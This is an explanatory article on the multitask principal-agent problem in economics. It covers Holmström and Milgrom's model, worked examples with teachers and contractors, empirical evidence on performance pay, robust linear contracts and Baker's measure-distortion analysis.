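# The multitask principal–agent problem: why rewarding what can be measured draws effort away from what cannot

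## Paying for performance when work has several parts

In economics, the multitask principal–agent problem is how to reward someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. The usual example is a schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well, but they measure curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing much less well. Because teaching time is limited, a teacher who earns more when scores rise has a reason to spend more of it on basic skills and less on the others.

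*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gave the problem its general form and used the example of test-based pay for teachers, which was then in dispute in the United States. Supporters expected it to make teachers work harder and care more about their pupils' success. Opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, and preferred a fixed wage to bonuses based on the few aspects of achievement that schools can measure. The paper gave the opponents a formal argument by showing that strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job draw effort away from the parts that nobody can measure. If those other parts matter enough, the best contract may include weak incentive pay or none at all.

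Rewarding measured performance sometimes leads to fraud as well as neglect of unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how investigators concluded that 44 of 56 schools in the Atlanta public system had cheated on a 2009 competency test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. He worries more about teaching to the test than about cheating, because it is legal, much harder to detect, and deprives pupils of skills that tests don't measure.

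Economists call the party who wants the work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort, so she bases pay on a performance measure, which is any recorded quantity that a reward can depend on, such as test scores, units produced or sales. These measures contain noise, or random variation that the agent does not control. A class may sit its test during a flu outbreak, or a salesman's best customer may go bankrupt. Most agents are also risk-averse, which means they prefer a certain sum to an uncertain one with a somewhat higher average. Basing pay on a noisy measure therefore motivates the agent but also exposes him to luck, and since he can refuse the job, the principal has to pay him more to accept that risk.

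### The model with one task

The multitask theory builds on an older theory of a single task. In the older theory, the agent chooses effort e, and the performance measure is x = e + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is linear in the measure, αx + β, where β is the fixed wage and α is the incentive rate, the extra pay for one more unit of x. Effort costs the agent C(e), expressed in money, and the coefficient r measures how strongly he dislikes risk.

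To compare a risky wage with a safe one, the model uses the agent's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that he would value exactly as much as the uncertain pay and the work together:

certainty equivalent = αe + β − C(e) − ½rα²σ²

The first two terms are the expected wage and the third is the cost of effort. The last is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to remove the uncertainty in his pay. The variance of his pay is α²σ², so doubling the incentive rate quadruples the premium. This form depends on the assumptions that the noise is normally distributed and that the agent's attitude to a given gamble does not change with his wealth.

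The agent increases his effort until its marginal cost, C′(e), equals α, the amount he earns from one more unit of effort. The principal, who is risk-neutral, receives a benefit B(e) and pays the wage. Their combined surplus is B(e) − C(e) − ½rα²σ². The fixed wage β drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other, so the best contract overall sets α to maximize this surplus.

A small increase in α has a gain and a cost. It raises effort by 1/C″, where C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort climbs; a low C″ means an agent who responds readily to money. Each extra unit of effort brings the principal B′, its marginal value, and costs the agent α, so the gain is (B′ − α)/C″. The cost is the rise in the risk premium, rασ². Setting the two equal gives the best incentive rate:

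α = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

If there is no noise, or the agent is indifferent to risk, the denominator is 1 and he should receive the full marginal value of his work, as if he had rented the business. Noise, risk aversion and effort that responds weakly to pay all lower the rate.

In an invented example, a worker makes picture frames worth $10 each to the firm, so B′ is 10. His cost of effort is ¼e² dollars, so C″ is 0.5. Random events move his daily count with a standard deviation of 4 frames, so σ² is 16. His r is 0.125, a much stronger dislike of risk than most people have, chosen to make the effect easy to see. Then rC″σ² is 1 and the best rate is $5 a frame, half of what a frame is worth. He makes 10 frames on average, worth $100. His effort costs $25 and the risk premium is another $25, leaving a surplus of $50 to divide. At the full $10 a frame he would make 20 frames, worth $200, but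 the effort would cost $100 and the risk premium would be $100, leaving no surplus. If better measurement cut the standard deviation to 2 frames, the best rate would rise to $8 and the surplus to $80.

On a fixed wage this worker produces nothing, which is an artefact of the cost function. With one task this does no harm, because any work they would do willingly without a bonus does not change the best bonus rate. When the job has several parts it matters a great deal, because a bonus for one part can draw effort away from work the worker would do willingly on a fixed wage.

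### Why the pay line is straight

Real contracts often pay by the piece or by commission, but convenience is a poor reason to rule out every other kind of contract. The economist James Mirrlees showed in 1975 that the one-task model gives strange answers when the contract is unrestricted. Suppose that noise in output is normally distributed and that the principal pays a flat wage unless output falls below some very low cutoff, in which case she imposes a drastic penalty. Output that low is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a diligent agent hardly ever suffers the penalty, and the threat keeps him diligent. By lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, the principal can come as close as she likes to the result she would get if she could watch his effort directly, yet no firm pays its staff this way.

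Holmström traces the trouble to the agent's lack of options in that version of the model, where the agent chooses his effort once, without seeing how the work is going. A real salesperson with a monthly target sees her running total. If she is far short near the end of the month, or has already passed the target, she can hold sales back and book them in the next month. Under a flat commission the next sale is always worth the same to her, so she gains nothing by moving it.

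Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved this formally. Their agent adjusts his effort continuously as he watches results accumulate through many small random shocks, and his taste for risk does not depend on his wealth. In that setting, the best contract of any shape makes pay a straight-line function of the final total, and the agent does best to work at a steady pace. The simple model above gives the same answer, despite its unrealistic assumptions that he chooses effort once and that the principal may use only straight-line pay.

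The cancellation has limits, which Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge in their 1991 paper. The model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where results build up through steady effort, so it suits piece rates and commissions best. They say they apply it more widely because it is so easy to work with. Their conclusions about asset ownership and job design depend on that wider use more than their conclusions about commissions do.

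### The puzzle of scarce incentive pay

Under the formula, incentive pay should be strong where output is easy to count and workers respond to money. If the frame-maker were a tenth as averse to risk, the best rate would be about $9.09 out of $10. Yet Holmström and Milgrom observed that employment contracts very often specify fixed wages, and that incentives inside firms are muted (zero or far below the value of the work), especially compared with those in markets. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary for the same kind of article.

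The evidence suggests that workers do respond to piece rates, so unresponsiveness is an unlikely reason that more firms don't use them. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear studied a large autoglass company that moved from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. He estimated a productivity gain of 20% to 36% of output, depending on what he held constant. In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, Shearer (2004) ran a field experiment in a tree-planting firm, comparing the same workers' daily output under both systems, and estimated a 20% gain from piece rates. Gains that large make it odd that more firms have not made the same change, but both jobs yield a product that a supervisor can count.

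How common incentive pay is depends on what one counts. Holmström says in his lecture that most employees receive fixed pay. Pierce and Gittleman, in *How prevalent is performance-related pay in the United States?*, found that jobs with some performance-related pay accounted for almost 40% of the hours Americans worked in 2013, and that this share was falling. Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent (2009), in *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality*, had instead used household survey data to report a rising share of jobs with bonuses, commissions or piece rates. Payroll records show a similar level in recent years. According to ADP Research's *The disappearing annual bonus*, the share of American workers who received a bonus peaked at nearly 44% in 2021. ADP Research put the share at 39.7% in 2024, based on the records of about 12 million private-sector workers.

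So incentive pay is not unusual, but the sums are small. HR Grapevine (2026), a trade publication, reports that bonuses make up about 3.5% of total gross pay across the US workforce, and reach roughly a quarter only for people who earn more than $250,000. Not every bonus rewards output, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What types of nonproduction bonuses are available to workers?* defines a class of cash payments that no formula ties directly to an individual's productivity. The remaining puzzle is why incentives are so weak, since many workers get something extra in a good year but few receive anything near the marginal value of their work.

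Noise may still partly explain weak incentives inside firms. Holmström credits the economist Oliver Williamson with another partial explanation, that performance measures inside a firm are less trustworthy than those a market supplies. The multitask theory adds a reason that applies even when one measure is perfect. If work on one task makes the others neither harder nor easier, and the noise in their measures is unrelated, the one-task formula sets the rate for each task separately. But if tasks compete for the same hours, a higher rate on one means the worker gives up more pay by spending time on another, so a rate that looks right for each task alone can be wrong for the job.

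### Kerr's folly

Managers knew the pattern before economists had a model of it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of Steven Kerr's classic 1975 management essay, collects cases of it. Society hopes that professors will teach well, but rewards them almost entirely for research. The best case is an insurance company that tried to reward accuracy in its claims division by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained about underpayment but not about overpayment, so new staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

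Kerr lists four causes. Two of them, managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and the greater visibility of some parts of a job, anticipate the later theory. The other two are hypocrisy, where the rewarder is getting what he wanted all along, and a concern for fairness or morality over efficiency. In some of his cases, including the insurance company, the problem is closer to distortion, where the measure responds to the wrong actions, than to competition between a measured task and an unmeasured one.

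Kerr's remedy is to find out what the organisation currently rewards and then reward the desired behaviour instead. This advice fails when the desired behaviour leaves no record. Kerr grants that some employees will do good work without any formal reward, but he calls their employer only "a fortunate bystander". Holmström and Milgrom also start from work that employees do willingly, but they conclude that the employer can cultivate it by not paying people to do something else.

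Boettger and Greer (1994) also disputed that every case is a folly. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system at odds with the stated hope can be deliberate. An outsider who collects such examples may therefore misjudge what the principal values.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the theory

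The theory makes two separate claims, one about how agents behave and one about how principals write contracts. Prendergast's (1999) survey, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay and less that firms design contracts as theory predicts. Controlled experiments test the behavioural claim most cleanly because the researcher sets the rewards and can often measure the neglected task as well, though they usually cover short periods and modest sums. Changes of pay scheme in real firms, schools and public services involve real careers and give people more time to learn the system, but other things change at the same time. Administrative records, such as those of job training programmes, can show in detail how people game a measure within one institution. Surveys of firms provide evidence on the contract-design claim, but firms choose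 their own arrangements, so a correlation between hard-to-measure work and fixed pay may have some other cause. Machine learning systems trained on imperfect scores have been studied through formal models and, more recently, direct experiments, but it is difficult to decide which parts of the argument need an agent who tires, fears risk and can quit.

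## Why weak or no incentive pay can be best

A school that wants more teaching of thinking skills can reward it directly, using whatever poor measure it has. It can also pay less for basic skills, so that a teacher loses less money by spending an hour on thinking skills instead. In his lecture, Holmström lists this first among the lessons of the multitask theory. A school with no measure of thinking skills has to rely on paying less for basic skills, and sometimes it should pay nothing for test scores, even if the tests measure basic skills accurately.

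### The best rates when the school can measure both tasks

Let t₁ be a teacher's effort on basic skills and t₂ his effort on thinking skills. Each type of skill has its own test. The tests have noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², and their noise is unrelated. The school pays the teacher a fixed wage, plus a rate α₁ on the first test and a rate α₂ on the second. The school's benefit is B(t₁, t₂) and the teacher's cost is C(t₁, t₂).

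Subscripts on B and C stand for rates of change. B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of t₁, and C₁ is the added cost to the teacher. C₁₁ is the rate at which C₁ rises with t₁, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it rises with t₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, because work on one makes work on the other more tiring. If it is negative, they are complements, as when preparing a lesson on one makes the other easier to teach.

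The teacher works on each task until the cost of another unit equals the pay for it, so C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = α₂. Suppose the school wants one more unit of t₁ and no change in t₂. The extra work raises C₁ by C₁₁, so the school has to raise α₁ by the same amount. It also raises C₂ by C₁₂, so the school has to raise α₂ as well, simply to stop the teacher drifting away from thinking skills. Both increases make his pay riskier. The extra unit brings the school and the teacher together a gain of B₁ − α₁, and at the best rates this equals the rise in the risk premium:

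B₁ − α₁ = r(σ₁²α₁C₁₁ + σ₂²α₂C₁₂)

The same equation holds for thinking skills with the subscripts exchanged. Holmström and Milgrom write the condition for any number of tasks as a single matrix equation:

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

Here α is the list of rates, B′ is the list of marginal values, [Cᵢⱼ] is the table of second derivatives of the cost, Σ is the table of noise variances and covariances, and I is the identity matrix.

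Suppose that one more unit of either task is worth 1 to the school, that C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, and that C₁₂ is ½. The basic-skills test has no noise, while the thinking-skills test has rσ₂² = ½. The best rates are then 2/3 on thinking skills and 5/6 on basic skills, although the school would set a rate of 1 if basic skills were the whole job. The school loses very little by lowering the basic-skills rate from 1 to 5/6. At a rate of 1, the burden on the teacher of the last unit of basic-skills teaching equals its value to the school, so nothing is lost when he drops it, and the time he frees makes thinking skills easier to encourage.

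The matrix equation includes how the tasks interact in the teacher's cost, but not how they interact in the school's benefit. Pupils who know their times tables may well reason better, which would make the two kinds of teaching complements for the school. This affects the bonus rates only through the marginal values B₁ and B₂. The teacher responds to his pay and his own costs, so the complementarity for the school doesn't change how he reacts to a bonus.

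### When one task leaves no record

Suppose the school has no measure of thinking skills. The teacher still teaches them up to the point where his marginal cost of doing so, C₂, is zero. One more unit of basic skills raises C₂ by C₁₂, so he cuts back on thinking skills by C₁₂/C₂₂ to return C₂ to zero. The extra unit of basic skills is therefore worth only B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the school.

The teacher also finds the extra unit easier to fit in, because he has made room for it by dropping something else. His marginal cost of basic skills climbs at C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ instead of C₁₁. Putting these two quantities into the one-task formula in place of B′ and C″ gives the best rate:

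α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

With substitutes, the numerator falls because each gain in basic skills comes with a loss in thinking skills. With complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the numerator rises because the bonus on the measured task also raises effort on the unmeasured one. The denominator is smaller whenever the tasks interact, since the teacher then responds more readily to money. This pushes the rate up, which for substitutes works against the fall in the numerator. Competition between the tasks therefore lowers the best rate on basic skills only when thinking skills are worth enough to the school, and would raise it if they were worth nothing.

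In an invented example, a unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1, in thousands of dollars. The teacher's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂), and rσ² is 0.5. The last term of the cost makes the early hours enjoyable, so on a fixed salary he chooses to do two-thirds of a unit of each. Raising the rate on basic skills by 0.1 adds about 0.13 units of basic skills and removes about 0.07 units of thinking skills. The formula gives a best rate of 0.5/1.375, or 4/11.

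| Rate on basic skills | Basic skills taught | Thinking skills taught | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed salary) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 4/11 (best rate) | 1.15 | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 2/3 (one-task formula) | 1.56 | 0.22 | 2.04 |
| 1 (full value) | 2.00 | 0 | 1.75 |

A modest bonus beats a fixed salary, but only by 0.12. Paying the full value of a unit does worse than paying no bonus, because the teacher stops teaching thinking skills and also bears considerable risk. A school that applied the one-task formula would set the rate nearly twice as high as it should.

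If a unit of thinking skills is worth 2 instead of 1, the numerator becomes 1 − 2 × ½ and the best rate is zero. More accurate tests would not change this, because the noise appears only in the denominator. If thinking skills are worth more than 2, the formula gives a negative rate, so the school would have to cut a teacher's pay as scores rose. A teacher could easily defeat that scheme by letting his class leave answers blank. Holmström and Milgrom point out that when the agent can lower the measure so easily, zero is the best rate over a range of values, even if the gain in tested skills does not exactly offset the loss in thinking skills.

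The same formula can also give an unusually strong bonus. If C₁₂ is −½ and the first version of the example is otherwise unchanged, the best rate is 12/11, slightly more than a unit of basic skills is worth.

### Tasks that compete hour for hour

In the example, the tasks compete only partly. In many jobs, though, the worker's cost of effort depends only on his total hours, t₁ + t₂, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task. If that hour brings him more on one task, he has no reason to spend any time on the other. He will do both only if an extra hour brings him the same on each, a condition economists call the equal compensation principle.

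Under the principle, a badly measured task lowers the best rate for an accurately measured one, because the two rates must be equal. The frame-maker in the earlier example produced frames worth $10 each, and his best rate was $5. Suppose that he must also look after the saws, that an inspector scores his care with three times the noise variance of the frame count, and that a unit of either task is worth $10 at the best division of his time. Because he bears both kinds of noise at the same rate, the denominator of the formula grows from 1 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 3, and the best common rate is $2. The firm counts frames as accurately as before but cuts the piece rate by more than half. If the inspector stops coming, the firm has no measure of care, and the only piece rate that keeps the saws in order is zero.

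### The home contractor

Holmström and Milgrom prove a stark version of this result, their Proposition 1, for a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel her house. She can measure whether he finishes on time, perhaps imperfectly. She cannot measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. Three assumptions are needed:

- His cost depends only on his total hours. It is lowest at some positive number of hours, T, which he would willingly work for a fixed price.
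- The homeowner values both punctuality and care.
- Without any care the job is worth nothing to her, however punctual he is.

Suppose the client pays a fixed price. The contractor bears no risk and works T hours, the amount he finds least burdensome. He does not mind how he divides those hours, so he follows her wishes. She picks the split that is best for her, and the work has value to her because that split includes some care.

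Now suppose she adds a bonus for punctuality. He earns extra for time spent on punctuality but not for time spent on care, so he spends all his hours on punctuality and the job is worth nothing to her. He also works at least as many hours as before and bears some risk, so the total surplus is lower than under the fixed price.

If instead she makes him lose money by being punctual, he puts no effort into punctuality and spends T hours on care. She could get the same division of his time under the fixed price, without the risk, by asking for it, so the fixed price is best.

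Risk is only an additional reason against the bonus and the penalty, so the conclusion still holds if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This is not true in the one-task theory, where the principal could rent the business to such an agent. The homeowner cannot do this because she alone enjoys a well-finished kitchen, and nobody else can observe its value well enough to put it in a contract.

Holmström and Milgrom use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a penalty for delay, although delays are frequent and very disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial building is more standardised, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can press for speed without losing quality. Holmström and Milgrom base this on general observation and give no figures. They also mention a rival explanation that doesn't depend on multitask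 theory, which is that homeowners change the design so often during the work that a deadline clause would become void.

### How much depends on willing work

The homeowner's fixed price works only because the contractor does some good work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy their work up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. The whole case for weak incentives depends on this assumption of baseline effort.

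If the teacher in the example dislikes every hour of teaching, the term −(t₁ + t₂) disappears from his cost. He never teaches thinking skills unless he is paid for it, so a bonus on basic skills can't draw effort away from them. The best bonus rate is 2/3, the same as with one task, however valuable thinking skills are. On a fixed salary he does nothing, so the weak-incentive contract that was nearly ideal before is now worthless.

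The best rate changes abruptly between the two cases. Multiply the enjoyment term by a number k, so that k = 1 is the original example and k = 0 is the teacher who dislikes every hour. With a unit of each task worth 1, the best rate stays at 4/11 until k falls to about 0.51. Below that point it jumps to 2/3, and the school gives up on thinking skills. The jump can't be found with a local condition such as the matrix equation, which assumes that the school wants some of both tasks. Holmström and Milgrom give the same warning about their own formula. They add that inducing even a little effort on a task the agent dislikes from the first minute has a fixed cost, because the school must first pay a rate high enough to get him started, with the risk that rate brings.

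The proof also relies on the contractor not caring how he divides his hours, so that on a fixed price he does what the homeowner asks. A real contractor might enjoy carpentry and hate answering the telephone. On a fixed price he would then spend much of his time on carpentry, and a small payment for returning calls might help. A fixed wage removes the distortion caused by the bonus, but the agent's own preferences still affect how he divides his effort.

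### When the neglected task is valuable but not essential

Proposition 1 also assumes that a job done without care is worth nothing. That is reasonable for a surgeon who skips the sterilising, but neglecting most tasks lowers the value of the work without destroying it. Suppose instead that an hour of measured work is always worth 1 and an hour of unmeasured work is always worth p. The worker's cost depends only on his total hours, T, and equals ½(T − 1)², so he would willingly work one hour for a fixed wage. As before, rσ² is 0.5.

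On a fixed wage, the worker works one hour, and the employer does best to ask him to spend it on whichever task is worth more. If that is the unmeasured task, the surplus is p. If the employer instead pays a bonus on the measured task, the best rate is 2/3. The worker then works an hour and two-thirds, all of it on the measured task, and the surplus is 4/3. So the fixed wage is better only if an hour of unmeasured work is worth over a third more than an hour of measured work. Otherwise the employer should pay the bonus, even though the unmeasured work won't get done.

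Later models often use benefits of this linear form because they are easy to handle. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024), for example, assumes that the principal's benefit is a linear function of effort on each task, and that she pays a separate rate on a noisy signal from each. No single task is essential under such a benefit, so the argument against any bonus for the home contractor does not apply. An employer who wants to use Proposition 1 needs to know how much value the job would lose if the unmeasured part went undone.

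Employees can do too much measured work even in a model where employers need no bonus to get it, and there cutting a bonus would not restore the balance. In *Overwhelmed by Routine Tasks*, Demougin and Helm (2022) model a firm and an employee who bargain over a contract. The job can include a routine task that both sides can verify and a skilled activity whose effort the firm cannot observe. Employees of medium skill do both kinds of work, and more people hold these mixed jobs than would be efficient. They also put too much effort into the routine task, without a matching increase in pay.

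### Imperfect substitutes and fragile schemes

Holmström and Milgrom list perfect substitution among the limitations of their analysis. The assumption treats all activities as competing equally for the agent's time and ignores the possibility that some help each other. It also makes Proposition 1 extreme, because even a one-cent bonus leads the contractor to drop all care. In the teacher example, where substitution is only partial, a one-cent bonus shifts effort slightly and the best bonus rate is usually above zero. The lesson that holds more generally is that incentives on the measured task should be lower the more closely the tasks compete and the more the unmeasured one matters, rather than that a fixed wage is always best.

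Some abruptness remains in later theory. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study agents such as a manager who oversees several projects, and they allow the tasks to be complements or substitutes. They work out the whole shape of the agent's payoff instead of using the first-order approach, which assumes that his best choice can be found by setting marginal cost equal to marginal pay. The payoff is convex at low levels of effort and concave at higher ones. A middling effort on the convex part is never his best choice, so he tends to do either a lot or nothing.

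This leads agents to concentrate their effort on too few tasks and, as a result, to take too little risk. The best schemes are also generally what Bond and Gomes call "fragile": small changes in underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. A principal who slightly misestimates costs and values may therefore lose much more than the smooth formulas above suggest. In the teacher example, by contrast, paying 2/3 instead of 4/11 loses less than a tenth of a unit of surplus.

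*Three connected problems* (2024) studies an agent with a very large number of interdependent tasks and finds a contract that is approximately best when the number is large. The mathematics is the same as for a principal who hires many cooperating agents. The paper also interprets the case of no interdependence as one where principal and agent are unaware of the links between tasks, perhaps because they lack the technical knowledge. The 1991 model makes the strong assumption that both parties know exactly how each task affects the cost of the others.

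### Would a cleverer contract do better?

These rates are all derived by assuming that pay is a straight-line function of the measure. Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 argument for straight-line pay extends to an agent who controls several processes at once, under the same conditions as in the one-task case. An employer who could use targets, thresholds or penalties might seem able to avoid the multitask problem.

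No reward for punctuality, whatever its form, can serve the homeowner better than paying the contractor a fixed price. Care earns him nothing, so he adds hours of care only while they are pleasant, which is until his total hours reach T. If he does any care at all, his total is T, and the homeowner can get the best division of those hours with a fixed price. If he does none, the job is worthless to her.

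In the teacher example, a nonlinear contract could do only slightly better than the best straight-line one. At most, it could control effort on basic skills without imposing any risk, which Mirrlees's drastic penalties would come close to doing. The teacher would still choose his own effort on thinking skills, and that effort would still fall by half a unit for each unit added to basic skills. The surplus would be at most 2.17, compared with 2.12 under the best straight-line contract and 2.67 if the school could control both tasks directly. About a tenth of the loss therefore comes from the shape of the pay line, and the rest comes from the lack of a measure of thinking skills.

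Another body of theory justifies linear pay without relying on the agent adjusting his effort continuously. Holmström traces it to a 1978 paper by Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro, who used it to explain why sharecroppers so often split the harvest fifty-fifty. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows some of the things her agent could do but suspects that there are others, and who judges each contract by the worst result it could lead to. If the agent is risk-neutral and his pay cannot fall below a floor, the best contract is linear.

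Suppose the principal gives the agent half of the output and knows of one way he can work, which produces $100 on average and costs him $20. That method leaves him $30 on average. He will switch to a method she doesn't know about only if it leaves him at least as well off, and since he receives half of the output, that method must produce at least $60 on average. The principal therefore gets at least $30 on average, whatever other methods he knows. A bonus for reaching a target doesn't protect her in this way, because the agent might know of a gamble that often reaches the target and otherwise ruins the output.

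The result holds quite widely. Walton and Carroll (2019), in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, extended it to counterparties with their own internal organisation, provided that their possible responses to a contract are varied enough and react to it in a suitable way. Alongside Carroll's theorem, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents one by Dütting and colleagues, which shows that straight-line pay is also best in the worst case when the principal knows the cost and average output of each action but not how the output varies around that average. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics. One important exception is that, in Carroll's setting, a principal who chooses at random between two straight-line contracts can guarantee herself strictly more than any single contract would.

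These theorems give little help with the multitask problem because they assume that the principal can base pay on what she wants. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) allows several observable outcomes and finds that the best non-random contract is linear in all of them, but one of those outcomes is the principal's own payoff before wages. A school has no measure of that payoff. If it pays a teacher half of the measured value of his pupils' test results, the reasoning about the known and unknown methods still shows that the measured value will be at least $60. It doesn't show that the pupils will learn anything, because an unknown method might raise their scores without teaching them.

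## Performance measures that reward the wrong mix of effort

With the home contractor, the damage comes from two tasks competing for the same hours. A second reason for weak incentives is that the agent's actions may raise the performance measure and the employer's true benefit in different proportions. This is enough to weaken incentives even if no tasks compete and the agent doesn't dislike risk. Kerr's insurance company used such a measure when it tracked complaints, which its clerks could reduce simply by overpaying.

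Economists call this mismatch distortion. Its opposite, congruity, is how closely the measure and the true benefit respond to the same actions. Distortion encourages gaming, in which workers raise the measure in ways that do not serve the employer's aim.

### An agent who knows when the measure is easy to raise

The economist George Baker set out the argument in 1992, in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*. In his model, the agent is indifferent to risk and can make only one kind of effort. Before starting work, the agent learns how much that effort will raise the performance measure that day and how much it will add to the employer's benefit, but the employer cannot write this information into the contract.

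In a hypothetical example, a support worker earns a piece rate for each customer request she closes. A unit of her effort is always worth 1 to the firm. On half of all days the requests are simple and a unit of effort closes three of them. On the other days they are hard and it closes only one. Effort e costs her ½e², so the surplus is highest, at 0.5 a day, when she puts in one unit every day.

If she could not tell the days apart, she would expect to close two requests per unit of effort, and at a rate of 0.5 she would do exactly one unit. But she can see the queue, so at that rate she does 1.5 units on simple days and 0.5 on hard ones, and the average surplus falls to 0.375. The firm does better by cutting the rate to 0.4. She then does 1.2 units on simple days and 0.4 on hard ones, and the average surplus rises to 0.4, the most any single piece rate can achieve.

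The loss arises because the piece rate rewards effort most on simple days, when effort is worth no more to the firm than usual. If the worker's effort were also worth three times as much to the firm on those days, the piece rate would lead her to work hardest when the firm wanted her to, and there would be no loss.

### The best rate for a distorted measure

The two kinds of day in this example work like two tasks. In 1994, the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie put the multitask problem in a form simple enough to solve completely. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, then used a multitask model to describe any performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

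The agent chooses an effort for each task, a = (a₁, a₂, …). The true benefit is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, so f₁ is the value of a unit of effort on the first task. The measure is g·a + ε, where g₁ is the number of points that unit adds and ε is noise with variance σ². The cost of effort is ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂² + …), so all tasks are equally hard and effort on one does not make effort on another harder. The employer cannot base pay on the benefit, so she pays a fixed wage plus α per point.

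An extra unit of effort on the first task earns the agent αg₁ and costs him a₁, so he sets a₁ equal to αg₁, and does the same for every other task. The combined surplus is then αf·g − ½α²|g|² − ½rα²σ², where r is his risk aversion as before. The best rate and the surplus it produces are:

α = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

surplus = ½(f·g)² / (|g|² + rσ²)

Without noise, the best rate, f·g/|g|², is the average value to the employer of the extra points the agent would earn if the rate went up. A point earned through the first task is worth f₁/g₁, and a point earned through the second is worth f₂/g₂. The average weights each value by that task's share of the extra points. Points earned through a useless activity count as zero, and points earned through a harmful one count as negative.

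Suppose a teacher can teach reading, teach arithmetic or coach pupils in test-taking tricks. A unit of effort on any of these raises the test score by one point, and the test has no noise. A unit of effort on reading or arithmetic is worth 1 to the school.

| Worth of a unit of coaching to the school | Best rate per point | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher has no way to coach | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
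| −1 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, coaching takes no time from other teaching, and the teacher doesn't mind risk. Even so, the best bonus shrinks as coaching becomes more harmful, and it falls to zero once a unit of coaching destroys as much value as the two useful units create.

A zero rate is less attractive here than it was for the home contractor, because this teacher does nothing on a fixed salary. Baseline effort would help in a different way here. If the teacher willingly did some reading and arithmetic without a bonus, the best rates in the table would stay the same, since the bonus adds effort on top. The school would keep the value of the willing work whatever the bonus rate, so a salary with no bonus would at least be worth paying.

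### Distortion against noise

It helps to picture f and g as arrows starting from the same point. The agent's effort always lies along the direction of g, and a higher rate only moves him further in that direction. Apart from risk, the surplus falls short of its ideal by half the squared distance between his effort and f, so the best the employer can do is stop him at the point on the line that is nearest to f. If θ is the angle between the two arrows, the surplus is:

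½|f|² × cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) derives this form from Baker's use of the cosine as an index of congruity. The first factor, ½|f|², is the surplus the employer would get if she could direct effort herself. The second, cos²θ, is the share that remains after distortion, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The third is the share that remains after noise. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio |g|²/σ², which compares the agent's influence on the measure with the influence of chance. Risk aversion affects only the third factor, so hiring an agent who doesn't mind risk does not reduce the loss from distortion.

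Selling the business to a risk-neutral agent would remove the loss, but Budde (2007) points out in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* that a manager's contribution to the firm's value may be inseparable from its other assets, leaving nothing distinct to sell.

Two invented measures show how the factors trade off. Suppose a job has two tasks, each worth 1 per unit, so f is (1, 1) and the best possible surplus is 1. Measure A counts the first task perfectly and leaves out the second, so g is (1, 0). Measure B rises by two points for each unit of the first task and one point for each unit of the second, so g is (2, 1).

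| Measure | Share left after distortion | Share left after noise | Best rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no noise | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, no noise | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B, rσ² = 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Without noise, B is much better, because its arrow is about 18 degrees from f, compared with 45 degrees for A's. Under B the agent does 1.2 units of the first task and 0.6 of the second, while under A he does only the first. When rσ² is 5, the employer has to halve the rate on B, which makes B worse than A even though it is less distorted. The two measures are equally good when rσ² is 4.

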